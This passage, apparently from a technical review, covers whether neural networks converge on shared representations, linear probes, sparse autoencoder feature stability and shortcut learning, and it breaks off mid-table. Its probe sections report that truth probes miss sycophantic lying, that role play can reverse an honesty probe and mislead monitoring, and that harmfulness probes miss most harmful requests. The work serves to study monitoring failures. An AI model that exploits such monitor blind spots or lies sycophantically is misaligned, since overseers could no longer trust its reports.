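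Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The score stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, and pairs of models of the same type kept their agreement as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the items within them differently. They also found that better language models tend to be more similar to vision models, but that this trend levelled off among recent models.

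The Aristotelian result is based on ten neighbours out of 1,024, the closest 1% of the collection, which may be a whole category. The "local" agreement that survived calibration could therefore be agreement on coarse categories, as Koepke and colleagues argue.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found a similar pattern with collections of 256 to 16,384 photographs. Quadrupling the collection roughly halved the overlap between vision and language models and reduced it by about a quarter for pairs of vision models. It made almost no difference for language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. Shi and colleagues emphasize that a larger collection with the same k tests agreement at shorter distances, so the fall in the score does not mean that the models agree less at any given scale. Even so, the differences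 among the three kinds of pairs suggest that detailed agreement depends on how similarly the models were trained.

### Which items are related and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores exact distances with global measures that depend on them. The difference in their results could therefore come from either the scale or the use of exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations with a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counts how many links two models' trees share.

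The overlap between trees rose with model size even after calibration. Across the 204 pairs of models, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with mutual nearest neighbours. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour when the models disagreed about the distance. When a 10% disagreement removed about 60% of the credit, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. With a penalty ten times as strict, both fell to less than 6%.

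Some fall in the scores was inevitable, because the penalty can only lower them. More informatively, the tendency of larger models to be more similar weakened at both scales as the penalty increased. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

The overlap between the trees overstates the evidence for global convergence. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example with six words, each tree has five links, and the two trees share the three that join robin with sparrow, chair with stool and apple with pear. The overlap is therefore 60%, even though the models disagree about how birds, furniture and fruit are related. In real vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The other links, which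 connect separate groups, overlapped more than expected by chance in almost all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

### Whether the global trend really disappears

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration of CKA. The score expected by chance depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, so it differs between layers. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold depends on the layer with the highest chance level, even if another layer produced the highest actual score. The following invented numbers show how this can reverse a trend.

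| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA, from a middle layer | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Threshold for that layer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest threshold among all layers | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Calibrated score for the middle layer alone | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Calibrated score for the highest over all layers | 0.33 | 0.17 |

In this example, the larger model is more similar to the vision model at the relevant layer, but calibration makes it look less similar because of an unrelated layer.

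Shi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by measuring the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, using the highest CKA score across all layers.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that whether networks converge globally remains an open question.

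That conclusion seems right, but their results do not re-establish the original claim. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few to show a statistically convincing trend. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score would preserve the direction of the trend in LLaMA-1, but it did not. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the vectors. In BLOOMZ, the trends for CKA and for mutual nearest neighbours at a middle layer were 0.70 and 0.84 when they prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, which includes limiting extreme values. When they only scaled each vector to the same length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. Even the better-supported trend in neighbours can therefore reverse when the vectors are prepared differently.

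### The same task with different geometry

Two networks can compute exactly the same outputs from different representations. For example, if one network doubles the first coordinate of every vector in its last hidden layer and halves the weights applied to that coordinate, its outputs stay the same but the distances between vectors change. More training data would not favour either version.

Shi and colleagues compared separate training runs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reconstruct their input, on distances, neighbours and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs met any of the three criteria for agreement at any finite amount of data they tried. With weight decay, or with very small starting weights, the runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards.

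The theory fitted larger image networks less closely. Shi and colleagues expected separate runs without weight decay to produce different neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs agreed. Something else in training apparently limits how much these networks differ, and the theory for linear networks does not explain what it is.

The training objective can also matter. In a small theoretical model, Shi and colleagues compared two objectives that both teach a learner which items belong together. With enough data, the distances among eight test items fell in the same order for both learners, but the distances themselves still differed. You and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger networks, although a difference in objective is only one possible explanation there. Across pretrained vision and language models, the order of many distances also differs.

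### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement among many scientists who worked independently is some evidence that they are right. Agreement among networks is weaker evidence because they often learn from the same or similar data, and so could learn the same shortcut.

The bird photographs without mismatches show why the theory of natural latents does not prevent this. Each photograph has two parts, the bird and the scenery. Either part determines whether the photograph belongs to the "water" group, and the researchers paired birds and scenery at random within each group, so the parts are independent given the group. The group is therefore an exact natural latent. Alice could work it out from the bird and Bob from the scenery, and their latents would match on every training photograph. But they would disagree about a puffin in a bamboo forest, which Alice would put in the water group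 and Bob would not. The theorem allows this because it covers only the distribution on which Alice and Bob agree.

Measures of similarity have the same limitation. Suppose two networks represent each photograph only by its predicted label, which one bases on the bird and the other on the background. On photographs where the bird and background match, their CKA is 1, although they use different rules. If the two types of bird are equally common and each appears equally often over water and land, their CKA is 0. Shuffling the photographs to calibrate the score would not reveal the problem, because it tests only whether the representations are related at all, and a correlation in the data can relate them as well as a shared concept can.

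Separately trained networks can learn the same shortcut. Shah and colleagues trained four kinds of image network on pictures of a digit above a vehicle, and all four relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Qin and colleagues trained networks to form questions but left the sentences that reveal the correct rule out of the training data, and none of the 50 runs learned it. Neither group reports how similar the networks' representations were, but their results show that changing the architecture or the random start does little to prevent shortcuts when the data favour the wrong rule.

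Two of the reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence also apply to shortcuts. Simplicity bias can lead every network to the same simple cue. Larger networks are also better at finding the optimum of the training objective, and on biased data a shortcut may be part of that optimum. In the idealized proof, networks represent which things occur together. If ducks and lakes each appear in 10% of scenes and together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. The best representation therefore places ducks close to lakes, whether or not the lake matters for recognizing a duck.

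The argument from many tasks is more promising, because a cue that works for one task often fails on another. A network that has to name birds, count them and describe their beaks gains less from relying on the water. Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, and acknowledge that special-purpose systems may do better with shortcuts. However, tasks drawn from the same data can share its correlations. For example, web photographs often show ducks on water, and captions often mention both. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, but do not claim that the biases will disappear. They also point out that researchers tend to build systems that imitate people and suit the available hardware, which could make models similar for reasons unrelated to reality.

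In a related objection from philosophy, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between representations cannot solve the *disjunction problem*. A vector that occurs in response to both ducks and empty lakes could stand for "duck" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could stand for "duck or lake" and be correct in both cases. Two models with the same vectors would agree under either interpretation. The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data have similar structure, but rejects the further claim that they converge on an underlying reality. It objects, among other things, that the idealized proof describes reality as a sequence of events, which are not representations, so representations cannot converge on it.

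Agreement between models should be stronger evidence that they learned the intended concept when their training data do not share accidental correlations. A language model that learned about ducks from anatomy books and a vision model that learned from photographs would have fewer shortcuts in common than two vision models trained on web photographs. The images and captions used to measure similarity do not distinguish agreement on the concept from agreement on a shortcut, because a picture of a duck on a lake and its caption both include the duck and the lake. A more direct test would be to train several networks on data with a known shortcut, then measure their similarity on cases where the shortcut and the intended concept give different answers.

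## Whether a concept has a stable representation inside one model

Comparing two networks is of limited use if either one represents the same concept differently from one input to the next. A network might represent "red" one way for circles and another way for squares, or stop separating true statements from false ones when a conversation becomes strange. Many methods for reading or changing the concepts in a language model assume that a concept's representation stays the same across inputs.

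### One concept, one direction

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept corresponds to one direction in a network's vector space, and this direction stays the same when other properties of the input change. In early word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". If the hypothesis is right, a probe can read a concept from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, and adding a multiple of the direction should change the concept without changing other properties.

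Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, since some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. They therefore argue that anyone making a claim about linear representations must name the model, layer, concept and dataset.

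Whether a test finds a concept in a model can depend on how the concept is defined. In a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" were right 99% of the time. Results also depend on the dataset. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", but under 30% of a larger set.

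In theory, a language model's last layer should represent concepts as directions. The model's log-odds between two next words, such as "he" and "she", are a weighted sum of the coordinates of the last layer's vector. If replacing a man with a woman shifts those log-odds by the same amount in every sentence, it must also move the vector by the same amount along the direction defined by the weights. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that, in a simplified model of language, learning to predict the next token produces linear representations of concepts. But Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer, whereas probes often work best in the middle layers.

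### Measuring whether a direction stays the same

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure stability with the cosine similarity between a concept's directions in two contexts. They call this quantity abstraction. It is narrower than the working definition of an abstraction, so "abstraction score" is a safer name. For colour, the direction among circles runs from the average vector for blue circles to the average vector for red ones:

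u_circles = mean(red circles) − mean(blue circles).

The direction among squares, u_squares, is defined in the same way, and the score is

α = (u_circles · u_squares) / (‖u_circles‖ ‖u_squares‖).

It is 1 if the two directions are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. Blue circles are centred on (0, 0) and red circles on (4, 0), and the circles scatter around these centres with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A colour probe trained on circles will use only the horizontal coordinate. Suppose we then apply the probe to squares, which have the same scatter and whose red and blue centres are also 4 apart.

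| Position of red squares relative to blue squares | Abstraction score | Error of the circle-trained probe on squares |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to the right | 1 | 2% |
| 2.4 to the right and 3.2 up | 0.6 | 12% |
| 4 up | 0 | 50% |
| 2.4 to the left and 3.2 up | −0.6 | 88% |

A new probe trained on squares would make only 2% errors in every row, so the colour of a square is always equally easy to read. What varies is whether the probe from one context works in the other. The figures in the last column come from a formula that Yang, Saxe and Latham derive for scores with a roughly normal distribution:

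error ≈ Φ(−α ‖u_squares‖ / 2σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the squares' scores along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In simulations with a deep ReLU network, the formula closely followed the actual error.

The formula assumes someone has moved the probe's threshold to the midpoint between red and blue squares. Without that adjustment, a probe can fail even with a score of 1. If all the squares in the first row were 3 units further to the right, a probe with its threshold still at 2 would call most blue squares red and be wrong 42% of the time.

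The score also depends on the scale of each coordinate, which can change without affecting the network's outputs. Doubling the horizontal coordinate, for example, would raise the 0.6 in the table to 0.83, although parallel directions would stay parallel. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

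### Why the score rises and falls during training

A concept's directions in two contexts consist of a shared part and a part that reverses between the contexts. In the second row of the table, the directions are (4, 0) and (2.4, 3.2). Their shared part is (3.2, 1.6), and the circles add (0.8, −1.6) to it while the squares subtract the same amount. If ν is the squared length of the reversing part divided by that of the shared part, and the two parts are perpendicular, then

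α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

In this example ν is 3.2/12.8, or 0.25, which gives the score of 0.6.

Yang, Saxe and Latham solve the whole course of training exactly for a network with one hidden layer and no activation functions. The data contain two concepts with two values each, such as colour and shape, in equal proportions. The solution also assumes that the data have certain symmetries and that the output weights are always the best ones for the current representation. After long training, the score approaches

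α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x is the ratio for the raw inputs and ν_y is the ratio for the targets that the network learns to produce.

The final score is therefore 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no reversing part. Labels that give colour and shape separately have none, which explains why earlier theories predicted perfect abstraction. The targets in next-token prediction are noisier. If the raw inputs score 0 and the targets score 0.6, the network's final score is 0.33. Extra layers bring the last layer's score closer to that of the targets, but a network with nine hidden layers would still reach only 0.55.

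The score can go much higher before it settles. Both parts grow exponentially at first, and the shared part grows faster if the inputs and targets together favour it. Smaller starting weights give the shared part more time to get ahead, so the score comes closer to 1. The shared part then grows more slowly, the reversing part catches up and the score falls. With very small starting weights, the score can stay near 1 for so long that anyone who stopped training then would think it permanent.

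Small image networks trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes behaved in broadly the same way. The score peaked higher when the starting weights were smaller, and it was higher in later layers. In one deep network, the score rose and fell before levelling off well below 1. These networks break most of the theory's assumptions, so it is encouraging that the results agree with the theory, but they agree only on the direction of each effect.

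The theory also predicts that common activation functions reduce a positive abstraction score. Yang, Saxe and Latham tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing the activation function from the block just before the vectors they measured. They used 18 concepts, such as the step from an English word to its Spanish translation, with 80 word pairs for each. The score improved for all 18, but probes became only about one percentage point more accurate in new contexts.

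### How many features of a sparse autoencoder recur

A probe looks for a concept that a researcher has chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* produces its own list of candidates. It is a small network, trained on the vectors from one layer of a larger network, that rewrites each vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

The directions d₁ to d_F form a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has coordinates. The term b is a fixed offset. Nearly all the coefficients f are zero for any one input. The popular TopK version enforces this by keeping only the k largest coefficients. Researchers call each dictionary entry a *feature* and label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

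If these features are the model's own concepts, a second autoencoder should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed, and paired the features of two runs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the weights that detect the feature and the direction it adds both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and 42% of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

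Both runs on Pythia found a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often". Only one found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That feature and many others found in only one run had clear meanings, so a clear meaning is not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

Later studies reported higher figures, partly because they measured different things. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed et al., 2025) argues that high consistency is possible with suitable design and training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) uses 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) compares three runs on Pythia-70M.

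| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Features shared by two runs on Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Average cosine similarity of paired features | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Features that recurred in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Features that recurred in at most 5% of other runs | 10% |
| Lim and colleagues | Features that recurred in both other runs, k = 64 | 64% |
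| Lim and colleagues | The same, k = 128 | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | The same, k = 256 | 3% |

The 0.80 is an average similarity, so it is consistent with the 30%. If 60% of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80. The drop at k = 256 is partly because only 21% of the features were active often enough to measure, but even among those, only about 16% were stable.

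The design of the autoencoder also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in an older type, which uses a penalty to keep coefficients small, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But it reproduced only 83% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found the older type more stable. Song and colleagues found the reverse in synthetic data, where TopK recovered the true features much better. Their autoencoders had the right number of features and the right k, values that nobody knows for a real language model.

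### Instability of the tool and instability of the model

These comparisons changed only the autoencoder, not the language model. The differences between runs therefore show that autoencoders can describe the same vectors in several ways, and are not evidence that the model's own representations are unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many features are unstable because autoencoders trained with different seeds use different directions to span much the same region of the vector space. Locations on a map can likewise be described by distances north and east or by distances northeast and northwest. In a synthetic test, 80 true features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features from the plane recurred only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself was partly recoverable. The researchers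 caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

The unstable features also mattered less. They were active less often and tended to respond to details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for how rarely they were active, and this still harmed the language model's predictions less than removing the stable ones. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%.

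*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two autoencoders can have the same dictionary, reconstruct the vectors equally well and still activate different features for the same input. For example, if a dictionary contains the directions right, up and diagonally up to the right, the vector (2, 1) can be written with two features as either 2 units right plus 1 up, or 1 unit right plus √2 units along the diagonal. The paper also shows that this ambiguity largely disappears if features that occur together are distinct enough and some other conditions hold.

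Recurrence is better evidence than a plausible label that a feature reflects something about the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but automatic labelling could still produce convincing descriptions of them. Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried predicting stability from a single run. Using six measurements from that run, their classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful measurement was how close a feature was to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more likely to recur, which surprised the researchers.

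### Whether probes work on new data

Probes for truthfulness and harmfulness test more directly whether a direction is stable, because researchers can train them on one dataset and apply them to another. Many studies report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, and it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

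Some probes for truth also work on kinds of data they weren't trained on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on short question answering, though only in more capable models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and transferred well among five types of truth. But they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another form of deception, which the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

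A probe that ranks false statements above true ones may be relying on a shortcut. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements without "not" were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC about 0), while those in the middle layers generalized well. Perhaps the early-layer probes detected whether the words in a statement belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France".

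The results for harmfulness are worse. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to detect malicious requests. One probe was 99.6% accurate on data like its training set, but it caught only 29.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 34.2% of those in AdvBench, two other datasets. This drop is unlikely to be due only to a badly placed threshold on a correct direction, because a probe trained on a different set wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless requests but caught only 7.5% of the harmful ones in HarmBench.

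A shared truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks and that the directions for different tasks lay in perpendicular subspaces. But suppose truth shifts a vector by (1, 3) in one dataset and by (1, −3) in another. The abstraction score is −0.8, so a probe trained on either dataset does badly on the other. Yet the first coordinate rises with truth in both, so a probe trained on both datasets could find it. Consistent with this, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a probe trained on all the types of data it studied did well on each of them. This shows that those types share a direction, but not that the direction would detect a new kind of lie.

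Further training can also change the directions. In the same paper, probes transferred between sycophancy and the five types of truth much better in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in the chat models made from them.

### When the context reverses a probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that representations can reverse within a single model without further training. They mainly used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a probe to separate factual from nonfactual answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. After this, the probe scored the nonfactual answers as more factual than the factual ones.

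The probe might have been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and obtained a probe that worked with and without the opposite-day instruction. They then replayed an existing conversation about whether an AI model is conscious. The probe still worked on general questions about science, but its scores reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences). A role play about chakras, in which the model began describing itself as a god, had the same effect. A science-fiction story clearly labelled as fiction had much less effect.

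Since the same probe still worked on general questions, the direction had not simply reversed. Lampinen and colleagues consider the possibility that the model was playing a role suggested by the conversation. A stable direction for "what this character would accept as true" would produce the same results. The model would then have a stable concept, but not the one the probe's label suggests, and anyone using the probe to monitor honesty could be misled when a conversation had led the model into such a role.

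### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can also read a property that the network never uses. One of the imaginary bird classifiers in the opening section used only the bird's body to choose its answer, but its representations kept information about the whole photograph. A probe could easily read the background from them, even though changing the background would not change the classifier's answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* leaves open whether language models use the truth directions that its probes find.

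A *causal intervention* addresses this by changing a representation inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should if the representation encodes the supposed concept. Li and Webb's flip rate is one example. Another is *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to a vector. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. Researchers can also remove a direction or, in *patching*, replace its value with the value from another input.

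In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained small transformers to fill in the hidden squares of boards that contained simple objects. Partway through the network, the vectors for related squares moved close together, even when the squares looked different. Experiments that manipulated these vectors indicated that the network relied on them for its predictions, which probing alone could not have established.

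An intervention can still give the wrong answer, because it may activate a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network stores colour in the first coordinate of a vector, as 1 for red and −1 for blue, but later layers respond only to the second coordinate, which is always 0 for ordinary inputs. A probe along the diagonal direction (1, 1) separates red from blue, so a researcher tests whether that direction represents colour. The researcher takes the vector for a red input, (1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal with the component from a blue input, (−1, 0). The result is (0, −1). Because the second coordinate is no longer 0, the output may change to "blue", although the network never uses colour on ordinary inputs.

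Lampinen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues on misleading interpretations of this kind. One safeguard is to check whether the altered vector resembles any the network produces by itself. It would also help to compare the effect of the alteration with that of a same-sized change in a random direction, because a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a network.

Like a low flip rate, an intervention that has no effect is only weak evidence that the network does not use the concept. The researcher may have removed only one of two copies of the information, or only one direction of the plane that encodes it.

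Steering along the same direction can also have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues found. A direction that controls an answer in an empty prompt may therefore do something else after twenty messages, which only a test in the later context can reveal.

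## What separates an abstraction from a shortcut

A network meant to detect birds could detect water instead, even if it represents water the same way in every context and uses that representation for every answer. Stability and use are therefore not enough to make a representation an abstraction. Other possible criteria are that the representation predicts well, is simple, is shared by other learners, holds across environments, and tracks the cause of the label. Each criterion excludes some shortcuts but has counterexamples.

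### Why a shortcut depends on the shift

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within the set of decision rules a network could follow. Only some of these rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts and the intended solution both belong to this last group, so only an out-of-distribution test can separate them.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates this with images of white stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons are smaller and always appear in the other two. A network could classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location, and all three rules give the same answers on test images that follow the same pattern. A simple three-layer network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location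 no longer matched the label.

| Rule | New images like those in training | Locations randomized | Sizes randomized | Shapes smudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Number of white pixels | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Location | Works | Fails | Works | Works |

Every rule in the table fails under one of the shifts. Most people would call shape the intended solution and ignore the last column, but shape would be the unreliable cue if the task were to sort smudged prints by what they originally showed. Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution, and someone has to choose that solution before the test can identify a shortcut.

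### Prediction, simplicity and agreement

Accurate prediction on new cases is a reasonable requirement for an abstraction, but shortcuts can meet it too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Testing the network on new scans from the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

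Simplicity is not a reliable way to tell an abstraction from a shortcut. The argument for it is that a rule with a short description is less likely to fit the data by luck, but a shortcut can be simpler than the true rule. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which complexity is measured by the size of a model's weights. In a simplified version of its example, an outcome is a million times its cause, and one of its effects is a million times the outcome in one environment and ten million times in another. Predicting the outcome from the cause takes a weight of a million, while predicting it from the effect takes a weight of a millionth or less. Training that favours small weights will therefore tend to use the effect, although its relation to the outcome varies between environments. Shortcuts can also be complex, like the memorized watermarks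 in the experiments by Marty and colleagues.

When learners' data share accidental correlations, their agreement on a feature is weak evidence that it is an abstraction, as the matching natural latents for the bird and the scenery showed. Networks can also agree on features that people do not notice.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it, often so slightly that people notice no difference. In a well-known case, a network labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many such errors come from real patterns in the data, although researchers first expected them to be quirks of individual networks.

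They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)]

is also positive, where δ is any change that an attacker may make. A *non-robust* feature is useful but fails this second condition.

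Suppose a score for ear shape is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a score for a faint pixel pattern is 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs. Either score identifies the animal perfectly. If an attacker can change either score by 0.02, a cat's ear score falls only to 0.98, but its pixel score falls to −0.01, the value for a dog.

To test whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10. They chose a target class for each image, changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

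| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% |
| Altered images, each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking because the visible features in that dataset consistently point to the wrong class. For example, if every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. The networks could do well on ordinary photographs only by learning something other than those visible features.

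Different kinds of network also tend to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that they have learned a human concept.

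Whether such a feature is a shortcut again depends on the shift. It works on new photographs but fails when someone deliberately makes small changes to them. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) suggests that some of these features may be real properties of objects that people cannot perceive, while others may be artifacts of deep learning. He compares the artifacts to lens flares, which can also help with prediction but are usually treated by scientists as obstacles. Both kinds predict well, so accuracy on held-out data cannot distinguish them.

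Later work suggests that non-robust features differ in kind. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some respond to small patterns that seem meaningless by themselves but are closely tied to features people recognize, while others are independent artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than predictive features. We therefore cannot tell whether a feature is a discovery or a defect just from the fact that people cannot see it.

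### Whether the rule is the same in every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues propose looking for relationships that do not change from one environment to another. Suppose 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on grass, and 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but the difference suggests the link depends on where people took the photographs. Researchers usually mix the photographs, which discards this information.

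In their method, a representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Φ supports an *invariant predictor* if the same w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment. For the usual training losses, this means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every environment. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) chooses Φ and w to

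minimize Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w is optimal for Φ in every environment e,

and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e.

One way to picture their numerical example is as a river. Upstream rainfall X₁ partly determines the water level Y, and a gauge gives a reading X₂ of the level. All three are measured from their averages:

- X₁ varies with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus other influences with variance σ².
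- X₂ is Y plus a measurement error with variance 1.

In the two training environments, σ² is 10 and 20. The table shows the best linear predictor of the water level in each.

| Predictor uses | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Gauge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Rain and gauge | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

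Only the predictor that uses rain alone keeps the same weight across environments, so IRM would choose it, although its errors are at least ten times as large as those of the predictors that use the gauge. If the gauge gets stuck at a reading of a million, the predictors that use it will be wrong by nearly a million, while the rain-only predictor will be unaffected. But they are more accurate until the gauge breaks, which is why more training data can favour environment-specific cues over a robust rule.

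Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on coloured digits. A digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
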